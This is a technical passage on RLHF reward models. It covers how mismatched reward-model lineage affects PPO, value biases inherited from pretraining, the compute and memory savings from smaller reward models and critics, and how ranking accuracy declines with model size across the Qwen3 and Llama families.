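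| Starting checkpoint | Comparisons | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT or RL | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

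The nine reward models in the first row all produced policies about as good as the DPO model. Above a fairly low threshold, a higher benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy. For example, the reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy that scored 59.8. Very poor reward models did harm the policy, and the worst one lowered its score to 38.0.

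The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, but the policies trained with them averaged only 55.6. That is 1.5 points above the starting policy, compared with a gain of 6.0 for the first group. One of the reward models trained on flipped preferences did as well in PPO as the best of these three. The three were still the best at choosing among 16 of the policy's responses, so they could evidently identify its good answers, but their scores worked badly as a training signal.

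These reward models had the same tokenizer, block design and size as the policy, so matching the architecture did not prevent the drop. Sharing a pretrained base did not prevent it either, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They differ in post-training, which Meta did for the first and the Allen Institute for the second. Two reward models in the first group started from Tulu 3 8B RL, a later checkpoint in the policy's line, and the policies trained with them reached 59.8 and 59.9. The reward model therefore apparently doesn't have to start from the same checkpoint as the policy.

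### How much the experiment can support

The evidence for a lineage effect comes from three reward models, one mismatched checkpoint and one policy, but some of the tests are quite well controlled. Among the reward models that took one pass over the Tulu comparisons at the same learning rate, the Llama-based one produced a policy that scored 56.4, and two Tulu-based ones produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. Among those trained on both sets of comparisons, two Llama-based reward models led to scores of 54.5 and 55.8, and a Tulu-based one led to 60.4. The gaps of roughly 3 to 6 points are well above the 1.2-point spread within the first group. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain them, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct might be an unusually bad match for this policy. Testing a second mismatched checkpoint would help to settle that.

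The strength of the KL penalty is another possible explanation. If one reward model's scores spread more widely than another's, the same penalty restrains the policy less. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with the Llama-based reward models at a penalty strength of 0.0325 and still found the gap. That makes the explanation less likely, but the scales of two reward models could differ by much more than the two penalty strengths do.

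Chat templates might also have contributed, because Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 mark the turns of a conversation differently. If the Llama-based reward models were trained on Llama's format and then received the policy's tokens unchanged during PPO, they would have scored conversations in an unfamiliar format. The team could have avoided this problem in best-of-N by formatting the text separately for each reward model. This explanation fails if the team trained every reward model with the same template.

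A reward model may also give clearly different scores to one policy's responses but similar scores to another's, which slows the second policy's training even if the model ranks the responses accurately. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this can happen under simplified conditions.

The effect of the training prompts is harder to isolate. Malik and colleagues attribute the drop of about two points for the two Skywork-only reward models to a mismatch between their training prompts and the PPO prompts. But the Skywork set has about 80,000 comparisons and the Tulu set 270,000, and their labels came from different sources. The Tulu set also includes responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, so reward models trained on it had already learned to judge the policy's writing. Any of these differences could have caused the drop.

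### Whether a smaller sibling counts

The experiment didn't vary the reward model's size, so it can't show whether a smaller sibling would behave like a matched or a mismatched reward model. A sibling that was pretrained separately has no lineage match in the strict sense, because none of its weights come from the policy.

A company might post-train the Qwen3-8B base model itself, then build its reward model from Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3-0.6B. The two models would differ in post-training, as the Llama and Tulu models in the experiment did, but also in pretrained weights, which Llama and Tulu shared. If differences in post-training caused the drop, this common arrangement could have the same problem.

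InstructGPT is some evidence against such a strict requirement. Its 6B reward model and 175B policy couldn't have shared weights, yet the resulting policy was strong enough to make the method standard. But OpenAI controlled the training of both models, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't compare a matched reward model with a mismatched one at that scale.

A developer could fine-tune the small sibling on the policy's own demonstrations before adding the scalar head. This takes little compute at 0.6B and would give the two models similar post-training, though no published experiment appears to have tested whether it prevents the drop. A pruned copy of the policy would be more directly related to it, but pruning would reduce its ability. Malik and colleagues advise developers to reproduce the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model within their own pipeline rather than simply download its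 checkpoint. That could include collecting comparisons on prompts similar to those PPO will use, which is possible at any model size.

### Traits that come from the base model

A reward model keeps some of the strengths and weaknesses of the language model it started as. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several 8B models on the same comparisons. On RewardBench 2, the one from the Llama 3.1 8B base scored 64.9, the one from Tulu 3 8B SFT 68.2, and the one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 72.8. For Qwen 2.5 7B, post-training raised the score from 68.2 to 73.3. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, which used a smaller preference dataset, had found more mixed effects of post-training.

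Reward models also inherited individual skills from the models they were built from. Those built from the later Tulu checkpoints did better in most areas than the one built from Tulu 3 8B SFT but scored lower on safety (about 86, compared with 89.8), in line with the abilities of the checkpoints themselves. Reward models built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct were unusually good at mathematics, like Qwen itself.

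Reward models also slightly prefer responses from their own base models. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and compared how reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen ranked them. Each group ranked its own base model's responses higher than the other two groups did. Because every group ranked the same responses, differences in response quality can't explain the result. The preference remained when the team separated the reward models by training data.

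A preference that adds the same amount to all of the policy's responses has no effect on training. But a reward model from another lineage might give extra points to the policy's responses that most resemble its own base model's style, and so reward the policy for imitating that style. This could have contributed to the drop in the PPO experiment, but Malik and colleagues didn't test whether it did.

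Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for a different kind of inherited preference. They used ten leading reward models based on Llama or Google's Gemma to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then used word lists from psychology to compare the scores of words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with those of words about communion, such as "love" and "family".

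Across 27 positively worded versions of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The effect was moderate. The ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, they included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

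To trace the difference to the language models themselves, Christian and colleagues used a result from the mathematics of RLHF. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that best satisfies the training objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Rearranging this gives the reward that would turn one language model into another:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

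where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Any two language models therefore imply a reward function, even if nobody trained one from the other. The raw ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the token's average probability:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ is its probability under Llama. A token that rises from 10% to 50% scores 0.48, while one that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores about 0.0000035. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom". "Love" came second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. Before instruction training, the two models' token probabilities showed the same division between agency and communion, so the division began in pretraining.

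Training on preferences reduces the difference but doesn't always remove it. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the same two language models, using identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 training steps and then stayed about constant. The gap largely closed only with about 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then reward models based on Qwen differed from both others. The experiments used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training the whole network might remove more of the inherited preference. The tests also used mainly one-word answers, which are much simpler than the responses in most RLHF runs.

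These preferences appear throughout a model family. Christian and colleagues compared Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B with Gemma 2 models from 2B to 27B, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs. The gap generally grew with model size. A small model therefore probably leans in the same direction as a large policy from its family, though less strongly.

Such preferences are unlikely to explain the PPO result by themselves, because the Llama and Tulu checkpoints came from the same pretrained model. But if a matched policy and reward model share a preference that the comparisons don't correct, the reward model will give high scores to what the policy already tends to write. A reward model from another family might catch some of these cases, but it would usually have a different tokenizer and might provide a worse training signal.

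## What a smaller reward model saves in compute and memory

A small reward model takes less compute to run only because of its size. Sharing the policy's tokenizer and block design saves engineering work but not compute. How much compute a smaller model saves depends heavily on the training algorithm. With PPO, a small reward model usually comes with a small critic, and together they can cut a run's arithmetic almost in half. GRPO has no critic, so the same reward model cuts the arithmetic by only about 15%.

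### Arithmetic per response token

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication. For each token, a transformer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. A training step takes about 6, with 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) also count a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass.

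Suppose the policy has $N$ parameters and the reward model has $M$. The reference model also has $N$, and a critic that starts from the reward model's weights has $M$.

| Work for each response token | FLOPs | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy generates the token | $2N$ | Yes | Yes |
| Reference model computes the token's probability | $2N$ | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model processes the token | $2M$ | Yes | Yes |
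| Critic predicts the reward still to come | $2M$ | Yes | No |
| Training step for the policy | $6N$ | Yes | Yes |
| Training step for the critic | $6M$ | Yes | No |

Adding up the rows gives

$$\text{PPO} \approx 10N + 10M, \qquad \text{GRPO} \approx 10N + 2M.$$

For an 8B policy, the totals in GFLOPs (billions of FLOPs) per response token are:

| | 8B reward model | 0.6B reward model | Saving |
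|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 160 | 86 | 46% |
| GRPO | 96 | 81 | 15% |

Using a smaller critic accounts for 59 of the 74 GFLOPs saved in PPO, and using a smaller reward model accounts for the other 15. The critic saves more because it needs a training step as well as a forward pass. A developer who used a 0.6B reward model but kept an 8B critic would save only 9% of the compute.

The reverse arrangement, an 8B reward model with a 0.6B critic, is more attractive. It would save 37%, so a developer who doubts a small reward model's accuracy can keep a large one and still get most of the benefit. The critic would then have to be initialized another way, since the reward model's weights wouldn't fit.

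Shrinking the reward model and critic below 0.6B saves little more compute. Going from 0.6B to 0.1B would lower PPO's total from 86 to 81 GFLOPs and GRPO's by 1 GFLOP. Even if the reward model and critic used no compute, PPO would save only 50% and GRPO 17% compared with using 8B models. The saving depends on the reward model's size relative to the policy's, so a very large policy can have a fairly large reward model that adds little to the total. By this count, InstructGPT's 175B policy with a 6B reward model and critic needed about 1,810 GFLOPs per token, compared with 3,500 if all the models had been 175B.

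### What the count assumes

The formulas assume that PPO and GRPO make one training pass over each response. Some developers make several, and each extra pass adds $6N$ for the policy and, with PPO, $6M$ for the critic. With four passes, the PPO saving stays at 46%, but the GRPO saving drops to 6% because the reward model still scores each response only once.

Many systems also run the policy over the finished response a second time to recompute its token probabilities. This adds $2N$ and lowers the saving to 42% for PPO and 13% for GRPO. Leaving out the reference model instead raises the GRPO saving to 18%.

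Prompt length has less effect on the relative saving. Every model processes the prompt as well as the response, so a longer prompt raises compute and memory use by similar proportions for all of them.

Long responses reduce the saving. The figure of 2 FLOPs per parameter leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which take more work as the text gets longer. That work depends on the number of layers and the combined width of the attention heads, which shrink less than the parameter count does. Based on parameter counts alone, the 8B Qwen3 model would do 13 times as much work per token as the 0.6B model. The formula that Besta and colleagues give, applied to the two configurations, puts the ratio at about 11 for a text of 4,096 tokens and about 5 for one of 32,768 tokens.

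### Memory

Training takes much more memory than scoring. A common set-up is mixed-precision training with Adam, an algorithm that keeps two running averages for every weight. Each parameter then needs about 16 bytes:

- 2 for the 16-bit weight that the network computes with
- 2 for its gradient, the direction in which to change it
- 4 for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight
- 8 for Adam's two running averages

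A frozen model needs only the 2-byte weights. In gigabytes, the totals for an 8B policy are:

| | 8B reward model | 0.6B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 128 | 128 |
| Reference model (frozen) | 16 | 16 |
| Reward model (frozen) | 16 | 1.2 |
| Critic (trained, PPO only) | 128 | 9.6 |
| **Total for PPO** | **288** | **155** |
| **Total for GRPO** | **160** | **145** |

The critic again accounts for most of the difference. The smaller models save 133 GB for PPO, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold, and about 15 GB for GRPO.

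These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a network keeps during training for the backward pass. According to Besta and colleagues, activation memory grows with the number of layers times the hidden width. That product is about five times as large for Qwen3-8B as for Qwen3-0.6B, so the critic's activations shrink by much less than its weights. A frozen reward model needs little activation memory because it can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them.

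A developer can also save memory without a smaller reward model. Besta and colleagues point out that frozen models are easy to compress, move to another device or run as a separate service. *WeChat-YATT* (2025) describes software that moves the policy into ordinary computer memory after generation and loads the reward model onto the GPUs in its place. The swap usually takes negligible time, but the delays add up when it happens often. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 63 GB a second as the maximum transfer rate between a processor and a recent NVIDIA GPU. At that rate, an 8B reward model's 16 GB of weights would take about a quarter of a second to move. A frozen reward model of that size is therefore rarely the reason a run doesn't fit in memory. Moving a trained critic with its 128 GB is harder, because both its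 weights and Adam's averages change at every step.

Freed memory can also speed up training by leaving room to process more responses at once. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi et al., 2023) reports a related effect: at small scale, doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled training speed, because each GPU held a smaller share of the models and had room for a larger batch.

### Why elapsed time falls less than arithmetic

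A policy generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all of the policy's weights from memory for each one. The weights of an 8B policy take up 16 GB. An NVIDIA A100 GPU can read about 2,000 GB a second, so each token takes at least 8 milliseconds and a 500-token response takes at least 4 seconds. The GPU's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

During scoring, the whole response already exists, so the reward model can process all 500 tokens in parallel after reading its weights once. For an 8B reward model, this takes about 8 trillion FLOPs, or 27 milliseconds at the A100's peak speed of roughly 300 trillion a second. A 0.6B model would need about 2 milliseconds. This cuts the arithmetic for scoring by more than 90%, but scoring took less than 1% of the time even with the 8B model.

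Real runs generate responses in batches, which narrows the gap between generation and scoring time because the GPU produces a token for every response each time it reads the weights. With 128 responses, generation could in principle still finish in a little over 4 seconds, while the 8B reward model would need about 3.4 seconds to score them. In practice, generation is much slower because the GPU must also read the stored keys and values of each response's earlier tokens, and the batch shrinks as shorter responses finish.

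*RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of that emptying. In a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, the median response had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. During one of the paper's runs, a copy of the policy with 24 unfinished responses produced 1,453 tokens a second, while another copy with only one left produced 103. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports GPU utilisation below 40% during generation on three types of GPU, and higher utilisation during scoring and training.

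### Measured time breakdowns

Generation is usually the longest part of a training step, but its share varies widely. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that generation took 49% of the average step in their own runs with fairly short responses, and 58% with long reasoning. The earlier studies they survey report about 70%, 85% and, for very long outputs, over 90%. Wang and colleagues report more than 68%.

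*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports timings for models that reason at length. With an 8B policy, generation took 373 seconds of a typical 462-second step, or 81%. In an earlier stage of the same project, computing the rewards took about 11 seconds in total over 150 steps, presumably because a program checked the answers. A smaller reward model would save nothing in a run like that.

Few papers time the reward model separately. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) cites 2023 measurements by Xiao and colleagues, who found that generation took over 85% of the time in a step and the training update roughly 10%. That leaves at most about 5% for everything else, including scoring. Pulipaka and colleagues infer that the reward model's share is probably very small, but they didn't measure it in a full training run.

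*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does list scoring as a separate item. For a 70B policy on 64 GPUs, with 128 responses of 512 tokens, it gives these times for a PPO step:

| Phase | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Generation | 30–45 |
| Scoring by the reward model | 5–8 |
| Reference model | 4–6 |
| PPO update, four passes | 8–12 |
| Copying the new weights to the generation software | 0–3 |

Scoring takes about a tenth of the step here. The ranges are round numbers and may be estimates rather than timings from a particular run, so they give only a rough share.

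No published study appears to have timed the same training run with a large and a small reward model, but the FLOP count gives an estimate. Suppose that the policy, reward model and critic all start at 8B, and that everything except generation takes time in proportion to its arithmetic. Outside generation, PPO does 144 GFLOPs per token, and switching to a 0.6B reward model and critic removes 74 of them. GRPO does 80 and loses 15. The time saved then depends on how much of the original step went to generation:

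| Generation's share of the original step | Time saved with PPO | Time saved with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 9% |
| 70% | 15% | 6% |
| 85% | 8% | 3% |

When generation takes 70% of the time, a 46% cut in PPO's arithmetic becomes a 15% cut in time. This estimate ignores any speed gained from larger batches, so a run short of memory could benefit more. It also assumes that the phases run one after another. If scoring overlaps with generation, the time saved could be smaller.

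### Placement and batching

How the developer assigns models to GPUs can matter as much as the FLOP count. In Yan and colleagues' baseline, a standard PPO set-up, seven GPUs handled generation and training and one held the reward model, which had 7B parameters in some experiments. That GPU could not start scoring until responses were finished. Their system, OPPO, sends each response to the reward model in chunks as the policy generates it, so most of the scoring is done when the policy finishes. Combined with a method for postponing unusually long responses, this made training 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast without a smaller reward model.

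Once scoring overlaps with generation like this, a smaller reward model may not shorten the step. But a 0.6B model needs so little memory that it could share a GPU with another model, which would give generation and training eight GPUs instead of seven. *RLHFless* (2026) describes the choice between separate and shared GPUs as a difficult trade-off. Putting models on separate GPUs leaves some GPUs underused, while models on the same GPU can run out of memory, slow each other down or lose time in switching.

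The way the software groups responses also has a large effect on scoring speed. GPUs process texts of equal length in a batch, so the software pads shorter texts with blank tokens. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two small reward models on a laptop GPU. One scored about 40 responses per second when it processed them one at a time, but only 10 per second in batches of eight with simple padding. When the software first grouped responses of similar length, the rate rose to 54 per second. A server GPU and a larger model would give different numbers, but a developer should probably check the batching before shrinking the reward model, because better batching doesn't reduce accuracy.

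### DeepSpeed-Chat

DeepSpeed-Chat is a well-known example of a very small reward model paired with a large policy. Yao and colleagues built it to run all three stages of the InstructGPT pipeline from a single script. In their main demonstration, the policy was OPT-13B and the reward model was OPT-350M, about a thirty-seventh of its size. They used the same reward model with a smaller policy and a larger one. Here are the times in hours:

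| Policy | GPUs | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model training | PPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | One A6000 (48 GB) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| OPT-13B | Eight A100s (40 GB) | 2.5 | 0.25 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| OPT-66B | 64 A100s (80 GB) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 9 |

Training the reward model took 15 minutes in the 13B run, less than 2% of the total training time. A developer could therefore retrain it on new comparisons with little added time. PPO took 79% of the total even with such a small reward model.

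If the critic was also 350M, the count above gives 133.5 GFLOPs per token for the 13B run, compared with 260 if the reward model and critic were as large as the policy. The two small models would account for less than 3% of the arithmetic. Generation is about a fifth of the total in this count, which matches the 20% that Yao and colleagues report. They add that generation can still take a large part of the elapsed time, since the policy must run once for every token it writes. In their timing of a 1.3B policy, generation took most of each step.

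DeepSpeed-Chat's reported speed is weak evidence of how much a small reward model helps. Yao and colleagues found their software up to 19 times as fast as other training software, largely because it generated responses more efficiently. They didn't report a run with a larger reward model, which would have shown how much time the small one saved.

They also report a total of 135 million tokens, but the 131,900 prompts and as many answers they describe, each 256 tokens long, come to only 67.5 million. An estimate of compute per token based on these runs could be wrong by a factor of two.

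More importantly, Yao and colleagues didn't report how accurately OPT-350M ranked responses, and they didn't test the trained policies on benchmarks or ask people to compare them with the starting model. Their evidence of quality is a short sample conversation in which the 13B model explains what Microsoft is. DeepSpeed-Chat showed that a developer could train a large policy quickly and cheaply with a tiny reward model, but it didn't show that the training improved the policy.

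### When scoring costs more

A smaller reward model saves more when scoring makes up more of the work, as in best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. For each response token, the policy uses $2N$ FLOPs and the reward model $2M$, where $N$ and $M$ are their parameter counts. With an 8B policy, switching from an 8B to a 0.6B reward model cuts the total from 32 to 17 GFLOPs per token, about the same proportion as with PPO. Drawing many samples also gives the GPU a big batch, so the policy generates more efficiently and scoring takes up a larger share of the time. In a chatbot, the user has to wait for that scoring before seeing the chosen answer.

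A smaller reward model saves the largest share of compute in data filtering, such as selecting good training examples, because the text already exists and all the compute goes to scoring it. Scoring 10 million responses of 500 tokens with an 8B model takes about $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or about 185 hours on an A100 running at 40% of its peak speed. A 0.6B model would need about 14 hours. Small reward models use so little compute that it is also practical to combine the scores of several.

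Evaluation can take a lot of compute for the same reason. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), four full rounds of RLHF took about 35 hours on a single A100, and scoring the results with a 7B reward model took another 18 hours.

Generative reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score, so their speed, like the policy's, is limited by how fast the GPU can read weights from memory. A 500-token judgement takes about as long to write as a 500-token response from a policy of the same size. A smaller reward model takes less time because the GPU has fewer weights to read for each token.

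Developers often choose large reward models anyway. Zhao and colleagues tested a 1.5B policy with a 9B reward model, and a 7B policy with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The latter is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about as much computation as a 3B model, but its weights take up 60 GB. Zhao and colleagues found that any fixed division of GPUs left some underused, because the amounts of generation, scoring and training change within each step. Their system, PivotRL, moves GPUs between the three tasks as needed, and it processed 1.5 to 2.05 times as much work as fixed divisions did. *G-Core* (2025) describes a simpler approach, which first divides the GPUs by rules of thumb, such as the number of parameters each model uses per token, then adjusts the division during training.

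*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the extra scoring in its method, which draws on written human critiques, raised the time for a training step with a 7B model from 156 to 289 seconds. Running the scoring alongside generation reduced that to 196 seconds, removing about 70% of the added time without a smaller model.

A smaller judge also saves less time when something other than its size causes the delay. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with language models scoring its answers against written criteria. Computing the rewards took a substantial share of the training time, partly because the judging ran on an outside service that limited concurrent requests.

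## How ranking accuracy changes with size

Smaller reward models generally rank responses less accurately than larger ones, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from size because most published reward models also differ in their base language models and training comparisons. The most useful experiments train every model on the same comparisons and change only its size.

### An early estimate from summarisation

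In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to judge summaries of Reddit posts. The training sets ranged from 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling model size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the training data raised it by about 1.1.

These two slopes give an exchange rate between size and data. Halving the model costs 1.8 points and doubling the data returns 1.1, so making up the loss takes 1.8/1.1, or about 1.64, doublings. That is about three times as many comparisons. For a model $k$ times smaller, the data must grow by a factor of

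$$k^{1.8/1.1} \approx k^{1.64}.$$

A reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B has about a thirteenth as many parameters as one built on Qwen3-8B. At these rates, it would lose about 6.6 points of ranking accuracy, and recovering them would take about 64 times as much data. A developer who had 64,000 comparisons for the large model would need about 4 million for the small one.

Stiennon and colleagues also gave two of their reward models some harder tests:

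| Test | 1.3B | 6.7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between summaries of news articles, after training only on Reddit posts | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Preferring a summary that a labeller had improved with small edits | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Preferring a correct summary to a copy with the people's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% | Not reported |

The larger model leads by 3.4 to 4.3 points, or 1.4 to 1.8 points per doubling in size, in line with the main estimate. In the last row, the 1.3B model chose the summary with the swapped roles 7.1% of the time and the 6.7B model 2.8%. The smaller model therefore made about two and a half times as many mistakes, although its accuracy was only 4.3 points lower.

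This exchange rate may not hold elsewhere. The summaries were only 24 to 48 tokens long, and judging one takes little knowledge beyond the post, whereas a reward model for a general assistant must also judge code, mathematics and medical claims. The calculation assumes that a small model gains as much from extra data as a large one, but a small model might run out of capacity first. It also extends the data slope far beyond the eightfold range that Stiennon and colleagues tested. Accuracy can't keep rising at a steady rate, because people disagree about which summary is better. The 6.7B model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single human.

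The estimate of how many more comparisons would make up for a smaller model also assumes that the new comparisons are as good as the old ones. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and checked their work throughout, which is hard to do for millions of comparisons.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

The best recent evidence comes from the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Liu and colleagues trained them all on the same 26 million comparisons, about 400 times as many as the summarisation models were trained on. They started with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public collections. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of these comparisons, and many of the labels were unreliable.

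Liu and colleagues cleaned the data in two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of comparisons, using search engines to verify facts and language models to run code. The team then trained a reward model, found the comparisons it ranked wrongly and retrieved similar ones from the pool. Several large language models labelled these, guided by human-labelled examples in their prompts. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons.

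The second stage needed no new human labels. Liu and colleagues trained another reward model only on the comparisons people had checked. They kept a comparison from the rest of the pool if its label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the label in 86% of the comparisons the filter kept, and with the opposite label in 92% of those it marked for reversal.

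This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons gave no improvement over the first reward model, trained on a small, carefully chosen set. But with about 290,000 filtered comparisons, an 8B model outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70B parameters. Adding data to make up for a small model could therefore bring no improvement if the extra labels are poor.

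Liu and colleagues tested the finished models on seven benchmarks:

- **RewardBench:** 2,985 comparisons in chat, safety and reasoning.
- **RewardBench 2:** the harder successor, mostly with one correct response out of four.
- **PPE Preference:** 16,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.
- **PPE Correctness:** responses to problems with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, coding and science.
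- **RMB:** 49 kinds of realistic task, with labels based on GPT-4's ratings.
- **RM-Bench:** pairs of responses with small differences in content, written in several styles.
- **JudgeBench:** difficult problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

Here are the separate scores behind the averages given earlier for the Qwen3 and Llama models:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
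|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 64.3 | 74.7 | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 77.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 68.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 67.4 | 72.1 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 74.5 | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 80.5 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 74.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 92.8 |
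| JudgeBench | 67.5 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 73.3 | 65.0 | 69.2 | 80.0 |

Across the Qwen3 family, each halving of model size lowers accuracy by an average of 2.3 points. On PPE Preference, which is closest to the summarisation experiment because people chose the response they liked better, the drop is 1.4 points. The 2020 estimate of 1.8 points falls between the two. The tasks are different, so the agreement could be partly luck, but it suggests that smaller models remain less accurate even when every model is given far more data.

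The loss on RewardBench 2 is much larger, at 4.6 points per halving, partly because the model must score the correct response above three others. If errors were independent, a model that compared each pair correctly 95% of the time would get all three comparisons right 86% of the time, and at 90% it would do so 73% of the time. The errors aren't really independent, but the example shows how a five-point loss on pairs can become a 13-point loss on groups of four. Best-of-N sampling also selects the top-scoring response from a group, so a small model's errors could matter more there than its accuracy on pairs suggests.

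The two families lose the most accuracy at different sizes. Qwen3's average falls faster as the models get smaller, by 2.6 points from 4B to 1.7B and 4.3 from 1.7B to 0.6B. Llama's largest drop is between 8B and 3B, and its average falls only another 4.8 points from 3B to 1B. If parameter count were the main cause, the two curves should look more alike. A developer can't use either curve to predict exactly how much accuracy another family would lose.

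### When a larger model scores lower

On JudgeBench, the Qwen3 scores rise from 67.5 at 0.6B to 72.9 at 1.7B, drop to 69.5 at 4B and rise again to 73.3 at 8B. Taken literally, these scores would make the 1.7B model a better choice than the 4B one for difficult problems.

The test is too small to show that the 4B model is less accurate than the 1.7B model, even though its overall score is 3.4 points lower. The published percentages match a set of 350 comparisons, with 154 in knowledge, 98 in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding. Based on those counts, the 4B model got nine fewer right. The overall score gives the four areas equal weight, so each coding comparison changes it by 0.6 points. Each overall score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so a 3.4-point drop could easily be due to chance. The 4B model also did better than the 1.7B model on the other six benchmarks.

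The same caution applies to strong results. On the JudgeBench mathematics problems, the Llama-based 3B model matched o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort setting. Both got 49 out of 56 right (87.5%). On the coding problems, the 3B model got 25 out of 42 right and o3-mini got all 42.

Gains from size can also be uneven for reward models that write out their reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, an 8B reasoning judge led to a slightly better policy than a 14B one.

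### Which errors grow as models shrink

An average score can hide the kinds of mistakes a small model makes. RewardBench 2 reports scores for its six areas separately. Factuality tests whether a reward model detects false statements, including subtle ones that a language model inserted on purpose. In Precise instructions, only one response follows a rule such as "Answer without the letter u". Safety covers when to comply with a request and when to refuse. In Focus, the wrong responses answer a slightly different question.

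The Ties prompts have several correct answers, such as the seven for "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and gives the correct answers similar scores. In RLHF, large score differences between equally good answers would teach the policy an arbitrary preference.

| Area | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
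|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 76.2 | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 66.2 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 59.6 | 69.4 | 77.6 |
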